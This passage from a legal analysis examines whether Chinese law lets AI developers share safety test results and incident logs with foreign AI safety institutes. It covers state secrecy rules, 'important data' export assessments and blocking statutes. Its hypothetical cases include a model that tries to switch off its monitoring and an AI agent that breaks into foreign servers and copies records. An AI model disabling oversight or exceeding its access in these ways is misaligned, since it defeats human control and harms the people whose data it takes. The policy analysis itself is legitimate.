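Those tests support classifying some findings. Suppose a company discovers that its model can break into a widely used type of network. A defence official might see this as an offensive tool that would lose value if foreign governments learned of it and prepared. If Chinese hospitals or ministries already used a model with a serious flaw, the official might see the flaw as a national weakness that an enemy could exploit. Either finding would come under the first test, on defence and public order. Elicitation techniques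 come under the second, on international competitiveness. The United States also conducts some of its cyber capability tests in secret, so the worry is not unique to China.

The fourth test, on reputation and foreign relations, is the broadest. News that Chinese models resist human control could embarrass the government even if it gave no one a technical advantage. Hiding a danger that later became public might embarrass it more, but under Article 9 only the harm from a leak counts.

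The case against classification is that some dangers threaten every country, so secrecy protects no advantage. Several Chinese scholars come close to this view in *Misuse of AI by Non-State Actors and Its Impact on International Security* (非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Lu Chuanying calls for countries to test frontier models jointly and regularly share research on their risks. Xiao Qian argues that no country can deal with AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons alone, and that governments should clearly define the real national security risks of AI so that the concept does not crowd out cooperation. They discuss policy, not secrecy law, but their reasoning is relevant to whether a leak would do any harm.

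Xiao also describes published foreign findings, including a RAND report in which three models from 2024 gave fairly accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from commercially available DNA. The general fact that a chatbot can help with such work is therefore already public, and Article 11 bars officials from making it a scientific secret. That bar does not cover a result about one unreleased Chinese model, because foreigners do not know it.

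Article 11 offers the shared-danger argument only limited support. It excludes a finding only if the finding lacks competitive value and has no bearing on defence or public order, and a finding about pathogens or cyberattacks plainly has such a bearing. The argument therefore has to rest on the absence of harm under Article 9. It is fairly persuasive for a short warning about pathogens, which would help foreign governments protect themselves without weakening China. It is less persuasive for cyberattacks, because Chinese agencies might want to use the ability described in the finding or keep foreign defenders from preparing for it.

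The full test method is harder to defend as harmless. Even in the Tsinghua collection, Lu proposes that countries pool only "non-sensitive" safety technology, and warns that malicious groups can study public information about safeguards to find ways around them. Sun Chenghao, another contributor, observes that the major powers hesitate to exchange counter-terrorism intelligence and AI models for fear of exposing sensitive data. Qi Haotian (2025) of Peking University, in *Beyond Dualism* (超越二元论), sorts international AI relations by how serious the risks are and how easily people can identify them. Qi argues that countries that judge the same risk differently will also differ in their willingness to cooperate, which suggests that one government may treat as a military secret what another considers a shared danger.

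The legal case for keeping a test result secret is strongest before the developer releases the model's weights, which is also when a warning would be most useful. Once anyone can download the weights, researchers abroad can repeat the test, and officials will find it hard to claim that they can control who knows the result.

On balance, the tests fit detailed methods and sample outputs much better than they fit a warning alone. To classify the warning as well, an official would have to rely on national reputation or a military interest in the capability.

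### Cases A and C

The same test result can have a different status depending on who paid for it:

| Who paid for the test | Position under the scientific secrecy and data rules |
|---|---|
| The company, with no state project | Probably no approval needed for a warning, unless a duty to refer the finding applies |
| A ministry, through an open grant | The company owes a report; the ministry may restrict it, and sensitive data need a review before release |
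| A ministry, through a classified contract | No disclosure of secret results without approval under Article 32 |

In Case A, the private company paid for its own test, so it has no duty to report to a funder. The science provisions could apply to it only through the duty to protect and refer a finding that meets the criteria in Article 9. If that duty applies, the company must hold back its warning to the UK AI Security Institute until an official decides, even though nobody has classified the finding.

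The better reading is that the duty does not apply to a company that does no secret work, because the State Secrets Law imposes it only on organs and units, and a ministry rule can't extend it on its own. The 2025 provisions are also narrower, requiring immediate referral only for matters that a list clearly covers. On this reading, the company could send a warning without getting approval under the scientific secrecy rules, but the intelligence offence would remain a risk, and a detailed test method might need an export licence.

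In Case C, the outcome depends mostly on the ministry's contract. If the work is classified, the commissioning ministry may be the competent authority under Article 32. It could then approve disclosure to the US government of results classified at the two lower levels and notify the science ministry afterwards. It would need the science ministry's prior approval only for a top-secret result, and that level seems hard to justify for a test of commercial models.

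If the contract is unclassified, the data are open in principle, but the exceptions for national security and trade secrets could cover most of them. The laboratory would have to review the disclosure, follow any restriction the ministry placed on the report, and protect work secrets. Removing the companies' names and the test prompts would reduce the trade secret problem.

Case C's finding fits the harm tests less well than Case A's. A model that tries to switch off its monitoring gives China no obvious weapon, and foreign developers have the same reason as Chinese ones to know about it. But the laboratory has less freedom than the private company, because a ministry commissioned its work. If a private foundation had paid for the same tests, no ministry would control the results as a client. The laboratory would still have to keep its agreements with the companies that supplied the models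 and, if it handled state secrets in other work, carry out a secrecy review before publishing the results.

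## Whether evaluation results and incident records are "important data"

A test result or incident log that no official has classified as a state secret may still be "important data", which can leave China only after a CAC security assessment. Private developers probably have more reason to worry about this label than about state secrecy, because it can apply to any company's data, regardless of who funded the work.

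### The duty to pass an assessment

Article 3 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) defines data as any record of information, electronic or not. An email to a foreign institute is therefore data, but a phone call probably isn't. The secrecy and espionage laws still apply to the call.

Article 21 of the Data Security Law creates a system for grading data by their importance and the harm a leak or misuse would do. A national coordination body and the ministries draw up a catalogue of important data, a term the article doesn't define, and regions and departments write more detailed catalogues for their own fields. Data that concern national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's lives or major public interests are core data. These are subject to a "stricter management system", the details of which the law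 leaves to other rules.

Under Article 31, operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids and telecoms networks, follow the Cybersecurity Law, which requires them to store important data and personal information in China and pass an assessment before sending either abroad. Other exporters follow rules from the CAC, which also require an assessment for important data but are more lenient on personal information. An AI developer counts as an operator of critical information infrastructure only if the regulator for its sector has designated it as one.

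A company that exports important data without an assessment faces a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan. In serious cases, the fine can reach 10 million yuan and the company can also lose its licence. The employees responsible can each be fined up to 1 million yuan.

### How a company learns that its data are important

Most companies learn that their data counts as important data from a catalogue or from their regulator. The industry ministry has guides for identifying important data in industry and telecoms, and Beijing's *Measures for the Negative List for Data Exports* (数据出境负面清单管理办法, 2026) direct companies there to use them. A draft guide for finance was open for comment until February 2026, according to Linklaters' *China new guidance on classifying data and identifying important data*. No ministry appears to have published a guide for AI models.

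The industry ministry is the most likely to fill this gap, because its data security measures, in force since 2023, cover software companies. They require a company to identify the important data it holds and file a catalogue of it with the ministry's local counterpart, which has 20 working days to review the catalogue. The regulator can also notify a company directly that its data is important. A developer that lists a dangerous test result in its catalogue may therefore prompt the regulator to issue a notice restricting the export of that result.

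Where a ministry has no rules of its own, companies fall back on the national standard GB/T 43697-2024, as Huld, in *China Releases Technical Standards Guiding the Classification of "Important" Data*, explains. The standard grades data by who or what a leak would harm, and how badly:

| Harm to | Especially serious | Serious | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Core | Core | Important |
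| The economy, social order or the public interest | Core | Important | General data |
| Only an organisation or individual | General data | General data | General data |

The first row, on national security, matters most for AI risk information. Any direct harm to national security makes data at least "important", and serious harm makes them "core". A company that accepts that its finding bears on national security can therefore avoid the "important" grade only by arguing that a leak would do no direct harm.

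An annex to the standard lists 18 factors, any one of which can make data important. In the Japanese translation in CISTEC's briefing on the standard (中国の推奨性国家標準, 2024), five of them could apply to AI risk information:

- data that bear on China's scientific strength, its international competitiveness or export-controlled items, with source code, experimental data and test reports among the examples;
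- system configurations, security evaluations and audit logs that someone could use to attack critical information infrastructure;
- undisclosed attack methods, ways of making attack tools, and undisclosed major vulnerabilities;
- biological data that someone could use to make biological weapons or commit bioterrorism;
- other data that may affect the security of a long list of fields, including AI.

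The law firm Linklaters, in *China: Guidelines on data classification and important data identification adopted*, compared the annex with a draft that leaked in 2023 and found that the reference to AI was new. The factor is better read as covering information that would help someone attack or subvert AI systems, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards, but not a bare statement that a model is unsafe. Read literally, it could cover almost every safety evaluation, but the standard treats data as important only if a leak could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety.

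In practice, the category seems narrower than the annex suggests. *China Trends and Developments* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, describes important data as regulated, non-public data that matter to national security and relate to regulators, state-owned enterprises, public-private projects or critical infrastructure. A private developer's tests of its own chatbot would mostly fall outside that description.

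### The March 2024 relaxation

In March 2024 the CAC issued its *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows*. Under Article 2, a company need not apply for an assessment of its data as important data unless a department or region has notified it that the data are important or has publicly declared them important. Before this, a cautious company had to guess whether its data met the criteria and bore the risk of guessing wrong.

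Huld concludes that regulators will consider data important only if they have explicitly identified them as such. That goes a little beyond the legal text, which removes the duty to apply for an assessment but keeps the duty to identify and report important data.

No national rule seems to have withdrawn the relaxation since. The State Council repeated it in Article 37 of the *Network Data Security Management Regulations*, in force since January 2025. State Council regulations have more authority than a CAC rule, so a ministry cannot cancel the relaxation alone. The CAC also published answers to companies' questions in April, May and October 2025. Yin and colleagues read these answers as allowing ordinary data and limited amounts of personal information to flow freely, while still requiring an assessment for important data.

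The national standard itself probably doesn't count as a public declaration, because it gives criteria for identifying important data and doesn't declare any particular data important. If publishing criteria were enough, every company would again have to guess whether its data was important, and the relaxation would achieve very little.

The relaxation also resolves much of Cory's complaint that regulators can label data as important after it has been exported. Regulators can still notify a company at any time, and the notice would cover later exports, including a fuller version of a warning already sent. But punishing the company for what it sent before the notice would be hard to reconcile with Article 37. The protection is weaker for core data, which the article does not mention.

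### What the negative lists cover

The same 2024 provisions let free trade zones write negative lists of data that require an assessment or another procedure before export. Companies in a listed industry may export their other data freely. Ten provincial-level zones had issued lists by 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Data policies for free trade zones*, and in spring 2026 Beijing and Shanghai extended theirs to companies throughout each city.

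A list meant to ease data exports can also serve as the public declaration that triggers an assessment. The AI section of the Beijing municipal government's *Negative List for Data Exports* (数据出境管理清单（负面清单）, 2025 edition) requires an assessment for "high-value sensitive data" related to the industry's competitiveness. Its examples include algorithm source code, foundation-model data and test data, and it applies to situations including product testing. On its face, this entry covers the results of a safety evaluation.

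The notes to the section, which is titled "AI training data", suggest otherwise. They confine it to exports of text, speech and image data in the samples used to train a model, which would leave out evaluation scores. But a strict reading of the notes would also exclude most of the entry's own examples, including source code. The reference rules attached to Beijing's measures give the narrower reading some support, because they list training data, source code, key components and control programs that may affect national security or the public interest, but not test data.

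If the narrower reading is right, evaluation results fall under the national rules and need an assessment only if there is a notice. A Beijing developer can ask for an answer by filing under the list, but it would be unwise to assume an answer.

The AI section has no entry for incidents or vulnerabilities, although other parts of the same list do:

| Industry | Safety information that needs an assessment |
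|---|---|
| Cars | Undisclosed major vulnerabilities in cars and connected-vehicle products |
| Self-driving vehicles | Threat intelligence, security incidents and hidden dangers; large sets of test data on accident scenes, if linked to vehicle locations |
| Civil aviation | Flight-data and cockpit-voice recordings from accidents |
| AI | None specific to safety |

Beijing's published list therefore includes the log of a robotaxi's security failure as important data, but not the log of a chatbot's failure. The drafters may have left AI incidents out deliberately, or may not have considered them. The city carried the AI section over from the first edition of 2024, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Cross-Border Data Transfer Negative List Measures Benefit Businesses Across Beijing* (2026). The measures also require officials to promptly add to the list any exported data that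 they find may affect national security.

The rules also depend on where an organization is based. The Shanghai municipal government's *Negative List for Data Exports* (数据出境管理清单（负面清单）, 2025 edition) covers reinsurance, shipping, meteorology and parts of commerce, and leaves every other industry to the national rules. A local entry on test data would affect the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence but not the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

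### Personal data in incident logs

Personal information has its own thresholds, which apply even if nothing in a log is important data. Companies count the people whose information they have sent abroad since 1 January of the current year, counting each person once. The table gives the rules for companies that do not operate critical infrastructure, and the higher thresholds that Beijing allows for AI training data.

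| Personal information exported | National rule | Beijing rule for AI training data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, under 100,000 people | No procedure | No procedure |
| Ordinary, 100,000 to 1 million people | Standard contract or certification | Same |
| Ordinary, over 1 million people | Security assessment | Same |
| Sensitive, under 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification | Same |
| Sensitive, over 10,000 people | Security assessment | Security assessment only above 50,000 people for audio or images, or 100,000 for text |

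Exporting a log that contains even one user's sensitive personal information, such as bank details, requires a standard contract or certification, even though a log with 90,000 account names needs neither. The retail section of Beijing's list also treats some less obvious items as sensitive, such as browsing records, device identifiers and login credentials, which are common in incident logs. Beijing's higher thresholds probably don't cover these logs, because they apply to training data.

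A standard contract is much faster than a security assessment. The company carries out its own impact assessment, signs the CAC's contract with the recipient, and may send the data once the contract takes effect. It then has ten working days to file the contract with the provincial cyberspace office. Under the contract, the recipient must accept Chinese law and supervision by Chinese regulators. A private company might agree to this, but a foreign government almost certainly would not.

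The 2024 provisions contain two exemptions that could matter after an AI incident. The first covers emergencies in which a company must send personal information abroad to protect the life, health or property of individuals. It would cover a warning that hackers are emptying the bank accounts of named people, but not one that protects only a company's property. The second covers personal information that a company collects abroad, processes in China and sends back out without adding any personal information or important data from China. Neither exemption covers important data, and the published rules have no emergency exception for it.

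### How a security assessment works

The procedure comes from the CAC's 2022 *Measures for the Security Assessment of Data Exports*, with a longer period of validity under the 2024 provisions:

1. The company assesses the export itself, covering its purpose and necessity, the amount and sensitivity of the data, and the recipient's ability to protect them.
2. It submits an application form, the self-assessment and the contract or other legal document that it intends to sign with the recipient. The provincial cyberspace office has five working days to check that the file is complete.
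3. The national CAC has seven working days to decide whether to accept the application.
4. The CAC consults the relevant ministries and specialist bodies. It has 45 working days to finish, but can extend this if the case is complicated or the file needs correction, with no upper limit.
5. An approval lasts three years, and the company can apply to extend it. If the CAC refuses, the company has 15 working days to request a reassessment, whose result is final.

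The ordinary time limits add up to 57 working days, or more than eleven weeks, excluding the time the company needs to prepare its file. The CAC also considers the data laws and security environment of the recipient's country, which could count against an American or British recipient however sound the warning is. The legal document must restrict the recipient from passing the data on, which raises the same difficulty for CAISI as the confidentiality agreement under secrecy law.

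The CAC's filing guide treats data stored in China as exported if someone abroad can view or download them, so a company that lets foreign investigators log in to its servers is still subject to the export rules.

### The power to review any data handling

The national security review under Article 24 of the Data Security Law can cover data that nobody has labelled important, so the March 2024 relaxation does not protect a company from it. The review decision is final, so the company cannot appeal to a higher agency or a court.

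No general procedure for Article 24 reviews seems to be public. The closest public procedure is the cybersecurity review, whose measures the CAC and other agencies revised in 2022. It covers network product purchases by critical infrastructure operators and data handling by online platforms. The provider of a popular chatbot probably counts as an online platform. A member agency of the review system can propose a case, and the review office then seeks approval from the party's central cyberspace commission. Reviewers consider, among other risks, the illegal export of core data, important data or large amounts of personal information.

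The initial review takes up to 30 working days, or 45 in a complicated case, and the agencies involved then have 15 more to comment. If they disagree, a special procedure follows, which normally takes up to another 90 working days but can be extended. Meanwhile, the company must take whatever steps the reviewers require to reduce the risk, which could include suspending further exports.

A review is poorly suited to stopping a single warning, because the warning will have arrived long before anyone opens a case. It is a more serious threat to a standing arrangement for a Chinese developer to send test results regularly to a foreign institute.

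### A score, a method, a log and a list of flaws

Whether an item meets the criteria for important data and whether it needs an assessment today are separate questions, because of the relaxation:

| Item | Does it meet the criteria? | Does it need an assessment now? |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Rarely, since a number gives an attacker little help | Probably not, with some doubt in Beijing |
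| Test method | Yes, if it contains attack techniques, pathogen protocols or controlled technology | Only after a notice or public declaration |
| Raw logs | Yes, if they expose critical Chinese networks or unpublished attack methods | Only after a notice or declaration, or above the personal data thresholds |
| List of exploitable flaws | Yes, if the flaws are major and undisclosed | Only after a notice or declaration, but a separate rule restricts sharing |

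The test method is the most likely of the four to be classified as important data later. Beijing's reference rules treat all data about technologies in the export catalogue as important, so an elicitation technique's status may depend on whether the catalogue covers it.

The separate rule on flaws comes from the 2021 provisions on vulnerabilities in network products, which the industry ministry, the CAC and the police ministry issued jointly. People who find and publish vulnerabilities may not give undisclosed ones to any foreign organisation or individual except the product's provider. A Chinese developer whose model finds a vulnerability in American software could therefore tell the software's provider but not the UK AI Security Institute. It is less clear whether the rule covers weaknesses in AI models themselves, such as a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, because the provisions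 were written with ordinary hardware and software in mind.

### Cases A and B under the data rules

In Case A, the private company can probably send the UK AI Security Institute a short warning and the scores without an assessment. The warning and scores contain no personal data, and on the facts given nobody has notified the company that such results are important data. A company in Beijing must also consider the "test data" entry, and might reasonably send the warning first and hold back the scores until the city responds.

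Sharing the full method with sample outputs is riskier. Outputs that set out a working cyberattack or a pathogen protocol closely match the standard's factors, so the company should identify them as important data and report them to its regulator. If the regulator agrees, the company needs an assessment before exporting them. If the regulator decides that a leak would seriously harm national security, the outputs are core data. Beijing's measures exclude core data from the negative list, and there appears to be no public procedure for exporting it.

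In Case B, the company should first separate the logged data about its Chinese users from the data that the agent copied from the foreign servers. An agent with only a few Chinese users may have copied the records of a million foreigners. The exemption for data collected abroad would arguably let the company return those records to the servers' owner, although its drafters surely meant it for outsourced data processing, not stolen files. The company would lose the exemption if it mixed in the Chinese users' data.

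The company could then delete the Chinese users' details where the servers' owner doesn't need them. If some sensitive details have to stay, a standard contract with the owner would normally be enough. The technical part of the logs needs no assessment unless it reveals something about critical networks in China and officials have labelled it important. If the agent got in through an unknown flaw in another company's software, the vulnerability rule may allow the Chinese company to tell the software's maker but not the servers' owner.

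The blocking rule in Article 36 of the Data Security Law applies to sharing data with the cybercrime police, even if the data are harmless.

### Weeks for approval, hours for a warning

An urgent warning about an AI agent that is still breaking into servers is useful for hours, or at most a few days. No approval procedure in the data rules works at that speed:

| Route | Official time limit before sending |
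|---|---|
| Unlabelled data without personal information | None |
| Standard contract | None, once both sides have signed and the contract is in effect |
| Filing under Beijing's negative list | Two stages of up to 10 working days each |
| Security assessment | 57 working days, extendable |
| Core data | No public procedure |

Chinese rules require much faster reporting at home. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a major cybersecurity incident, and most other network operators have had four. Officials may know about a serious AI incident within hours, while the company that reported it waits months for permission to send the details abroad. Article 23 of the Data Security Law requires the authorities to warn the public promptly about data security incidents, but it has no provision on warning foreign governments.

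A developer could reduce the delay by seeking approval for an incident form, with set fields and a named recipient, before it has anything to report, because both a security assessment and a Beijing filing last three years. Beijing's filing requires little more than an application form, identity documents and a signed commitment, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Filing Guide for the Negative List* (负面清单申报指南, 2026). The city's measures also mention a "green channel" for security assessments but set no shorter deadline for it.

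Advance approval suits incident records better than dangerous-capability findings. A developer can predict that a log will contain times, network addresses and the names of affected software, but it can't describe a capability it hasn't yet discovered. If the finding goes beyond what the CAC approved, the developer has to apply again.

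## Whether a foreign AI safety institute falls under the blocking rules

China's blocking rules depend mainly on who receives the information, so even a benchmark score that clearly isn't important data needs approval before it goes to a foreign court or police force. It is less clear whether the rules also cover a government body that tests AI models but has no power to punish anyone.

### Three blocking provisions

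Article 36 of the Data Security Law is the broadest blocking rule. It bars organisations and individuals in China from providing data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement authorities without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. The Chinese authorities handle foreign requests for such data under treaties or on the principles of equality and reciprocity.

Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies the same rule to personal information. Article 4 of the 2018 law on international criminal judicial assistance forbids anyone in China to give foreign countries evidence or other help covered by that law without official consent. Zhou, Li and Chen (2021) point out in *How would the Data Security Law Impact Cross-Border Compliance Investigations and Litigations?* that the 2018 law applies only to criminal proceedings, whereas Article 36 of the Data Security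 Law has no such limit.

| Provision | What needs approval | Highest fine on a company | Highest fine on an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Any data stored in China | 5 million yuan | 500,000 yuan |
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 | Personal information stored in China | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover | 1 million yuan |
| 2018 criminal assistance law, Article 4 | Evidence and assistance for foreign criminal proceedings | None in the law itself | None in the law itself |

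The top fines apply only to serious cases, in which a company can also lose its business licence. For an ordinary breach of Article 36, the fine is 100,000 to 1 million yuan for the company and 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for the people responsible. According to Zhou and colleagues, these people could include the head of compliance or the senior manager who made the final decision to send the data. In an AI company, that might be the head of safety.

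### Volunteered data

The legislature widened Article 36 with each draft. The first, released in July 2020, covered only data that a foreign law enforcement agency had requested, and set no penalty. The second, in April 2021, added judicial agencies and a fine of up to 1 million yuan on companies, but still covered only data that the foreign agency had requested. The final text of June 2021 removed the requirement of a request and raised the maximum fine to 5 million yuan. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a company now needs approval even to volunteer data to a foreign authority, and apply this to financial filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

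A Chinese developer can't rely on the fact that nobody asked for its warning, because the legislators removed the narrower wording from the draft. A company could still argue that the ban only supports the preceding sentence, which is about requests. Lawyers do not always describe the rule in the same way either. Chen (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, states it once with no mention of a request and once as a ban on providing data "as requested". But the drafting history is better evidence of what the ban covers.

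The final text is narrower in one respect, since it covers only organisations and individuals in China. It also applies only to data stored there. Zhou and colleagues think that data generated in China but collected and stored directly abroad are probably outside the article. A Chinese company still falls under the article if it moves data abroad and then gives them to a foreign authority, or knowingly helps a foreign affiliate do so. If the affiliate acts entirely on its own, the Chinese company's position is uncertain.

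### Which bodies enforce the law?

The Data Security Law does not define "judicial or law enforcement" body. Zhou and colleagues suggest that, read literally, the phrase could cover American state and federal courts and any part of the executive branch, such as the Department of Justice or the SEC. The Chinese word for law enforcement, *zhifa* (执法), includes the work of administrative regulators as well as the police, so a regulator that inspects and fines companies fits easily.

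The literal reading goes too far if it takes in every government office. The legislators could have written "foreign government bodies" and did not. Article 36 also refers to treaties, equality and reciprocity, which are the usual terms of legal assistance between states, and a laboratory that tests models by agreement with their developers isn't asking for legal assistance. The better test is probably whether the recipient can use the data to investigate or punish someone. No Chinese official guidance on AI safety institutes appears to be public, so a company would have to apply this test itself:

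| Recipient | What it can do | Probable status under Article 36 |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models and does research within the science ministry; cannot fine anyone or compel disclosure | Outside |
| CAISI | Tests models by agreement, but is part of the US Department of Commerce, which enforces export controls | Doubtful |
| EU AI Office | Supervises large AI models for the European Commission, which can demand documents and impose fines | Inside |
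| A US state attorney general | Investigates companies and sues them | Inside |

CAISI's status depends on whether the "body" is the centre alone or the whole Commerce Department. The department's export control office could use a test result from a Chinese company against that company, and a cautious lawyer would assume that the two offices share information. The British institute is easier to defend as a recipient, but its team on criminal misuse of AI works with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. A Chinese company could ask for a written promise that its warning will be used only for safety research. That would help show the purpose of the disclosure, though the institute probably couldn't promise to withhold evidence of a crime from the police.

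Among the specialised AI bodies, the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, most clearly falls under the blocking rules. The security-scanner company Nuctech cited Article 36 against another part of the Commission in a subsidy dispute, according to the EU General Court's *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024). The court recorded the argument but did not decide whether the article covered the Commission. But the Commission plainly acts as an enforcement authority when it inspects offices and threatens fines, and it has similar powers over the providers of large AI models.

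### Who can approve a disclosure

Article 36 requires approval from "the competent authorities" but does not identify them. Zhou and colleagues noted this gap in 2021 and expected implementing rules to fill it soon, but no general procedure seems to be public yet.

China has civil and criminal procedures for providing evidence for foreign legal proceedings, and both start with a foreign request. In civil cases, the Ministry of Justice handles requests under the Hague Evidence Convention. In criminal cases, a foreign government applies through the ministry or another designated channel, and the Chinese courts, prosecutors, police or state security authorities decide, depending on the subject. A company that wants to volunteer a warning has no such request, and would have to persuade an office to consider a type of application that may not exist.

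The CAC is the obvious agency for an AI company to approach, but its clearance of a data export would not necessarily count as approval under Article 36. Zhou and colleagues recommend that applicants remove sensitive data, limit the rest to what is necessary, and assess the possible harm to national security and to other people. They also report that companies have applied both formally and informally under the 2018 law. But Article 36 sets no deadline for a decision, so a company facing an emergency could not count on an answer in time.

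### The 2026 regulations

In April 2026, the State Council added a set of 20 articles against what it calls improper extraterritorial jurisdiction. They target foreign measures that violate international law and harm China or its citizens and companies, as Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) explains. The translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities* (2026) sets out how they work:

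1. The State Council's "rule of law" department, which Squire Patton Boggs identifies as the Ministry of Justice, examines a foreign measure with other agencies. Among other things, they consider whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection to the conduct it is trying to regulate.
2. If they find the measure improper, the ministry may announce this. Nobody may then carry out the measure or help to do so.
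3. A Chinese citizen or organisation that has to comply because of special circumstances can apply for an exemption of limited scope.
4. Officials can inspect the premises of anyone they suspect of complying, copy documents and issue a prohibition order. Breaking an order can lead to fines, whose size the regulations do not specify, and to limits on trade, data transfers and travel. Chinese parties harmed by someone's compliance can also sue for compensation.

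These regulations cover more people than Article 36. *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition* (Mei, 2026) emphasises that a ban binds any organisation or individual, Chinese or not. Mei thinks, however, that enforcement against European entities with no assets in China would be largely symbolic. The regulations are also narrower than Article 36 in one respect, because they apply only to a foreign "measure". A company that warns the UK AI Security Institute without being asked is not carrying out a foreign measure, so the regulations give officials no obvious basis for stopping it.

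The regulations also do not replace Article 36, because their Article 19 gives priority to any relevant provisions in data security or judicial assistance laws. A company exempted from a ban would therefore probably still need approval to hand over data stored in China.

MOFCOM's older blocking rules, from 2021, matter less because they cover foreign laws that improperly restrict Chinese companies' business with third countries, and a request for an AI incident log would not normally restrict such business. MOFCOM first used the rules on 2 May 2026, against US sanctions on five Chinese refineries, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026).

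### The orders of May and August 2026

Both of the Ministry of Justice's orders against the EU concern the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, under which the European Commission investigates whether foreign government support gives companies an unfair advantage. In April 2024, inspectors went to Nuctech's offices in Poland and the Netherlands and asked for the contents of employees' mailboxes, which were on the parent company's servers in China. *EU court questions Nuctech’s ‘accessibility’ of Chinese information in FSR raid* (Crofts, 2026) reports that Nuctech later told EU judges that officials had made it hand over digital information "under duress", despite the risk of breaking China's data security law.

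On 15 May 2026, the Ministry of Justice declared the Commission's cross-border investigative practices in the case improper and forbade anyone to assist with them. Its spokesperson objected that the Commission had arbitrarily demanded broad and unnecessary information located in China, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China’s Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026). MOFCOM also complained that the Commission had compelled Chinese banks to cooperate.

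The order of 19 August concerned the online retailer JD.com, which wanted to buy the German electronics chain Ceconomy. According to a Shenzhen government trade bulletin, the ministry gave almost the same reasons and again forbade anyone to carry out or assist the investigative practices. The Commission continued despite the order. On 3 November it approved the takeover with conditions, having found that JD.com had received Chinese subsidies liable to distort the EU market, according to The Brussels Times' *EU clears JD.com’s takeover of German chain, flags subsidies as market risk* (2026). It is not clear whether JD.com withheld any documents, had already supplied them or obtained an exemption.

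The two orders are poor evidence that Beijing would object to a safety warning. In both cases, a regulator with the power to fine had demanded a wide range of commercial information. A one-page incident report is much less intrusive, and an AI safety institute that accepts voluntary reports demands nothing. But if the EU AI Office asked a Chinese developer for internal emails, training records and source code after an incident, the ministry could make almost the same complaint.

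### Foreign courts and the Chinese-law defence

A European court will probably give little help to a company that Chinese law forbids to hand over information a foreign authority demands. On 12 August 2024, the president of the EU General Court refused to suspend the Commission's inspection of Nuctech. The president reasoned that companies could otherwise defeat investigations by storing their data outside the EU, and that EU law, not Chinese law, determined whether the Commission's decision was valid. Nuctech's European subsidiaries had also not shown that the Chinese provisions covered the requested information, or that they had sought the authorisation they said they needed.

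The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, refused interim relief on appeal in March 2025. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026), it treated the risk of Chinese administrative fines as essentially financial damage and found the risk of criminal punishment or a lost licence too uncertain or poorly supported. Both rulings concerned temporary relief, and neither court has settled which foreign bodies Article 36 covers. The main case was still open in June 2026.

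The new orders give companies better evidence that Chinese law forbids them to comply. Geopolitechs doubts that this will change the outcome, because the Commission has long drawn unfavourable conclusions when Chinese banks withheld loan records citing confidentiality, and EU courts have supported it. American courts are somewhat more willing to weigh the foreign country's interests, but the US Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* (1987) that a French blocking statute did not remove an American court's power to order the production of documents.

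A developer that wants to rely on Article 36 abroad should apply for Chinese approval and keep proof that it did, because a refusal would be a more convincing defence than a general claim that the law is strict.

### Foreign duties to report AI incidents

Chinese developers that offer large models abroad may have to report incidents to foreign authorities. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53, a state law on the most powerful models, both contain such a duty:

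| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| What to report | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | Critical safety incidents, including some loss-of-control events |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services |
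| Deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| In force | Duty since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 |

The EU has moved to postpone the AI Act's separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems. A Chinese developer would not have to report under any of these duties if its model is below the thresholds or if it does no business in the EU or California.

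The conflict is clearest in the EU. If a Chinese developer's model causes a serious incident in Germany and the records that explain it are on servers in Hangzhou, EU law requires the developer to report without undue delay. But the AI Office is almost certainly a law enforcement body under Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, so the developer first needs approval from a Chinese authority that the law doesn't name. Reporting without approval risks a Chinese fine and, in a serious case, the loss of the developer's licence, while waiting risks an EU fine that could be much larger.

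The California conflict is less direct. The Office of Emergency Services manages disasters and does not obviously enforce the law in the ordinary sense. But the state attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report, and the office may pass reports to other state agencies and the federal government. If there is an imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police, within 24 hours. A report to the police about data stored in China clearly needs approval.

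The Ministry of Justice does not appear to have issued any order against either of these AI laws. The conflict comes from Article 36 alone, which requires approval but doesn't declare the foreign duty illegitimate. If the ministry did find one of the laws improper, the developer would probably need an exemption as well as approval under Article 36. Simmons & Simmons expect the rulings on EU access to data stored abroad to affect other fields, possibly including AI law.

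A developer can avoid some of this by keeping the logs of its European service in Europe and having staff there write reports from them. This works for reporting the time, place and visible effects of an incident, but less well for reporting the cause, because the engineers who can explain why the model failed may be in China, and their analysis would be data stored in China.

### Cases A and B under the blocking rules

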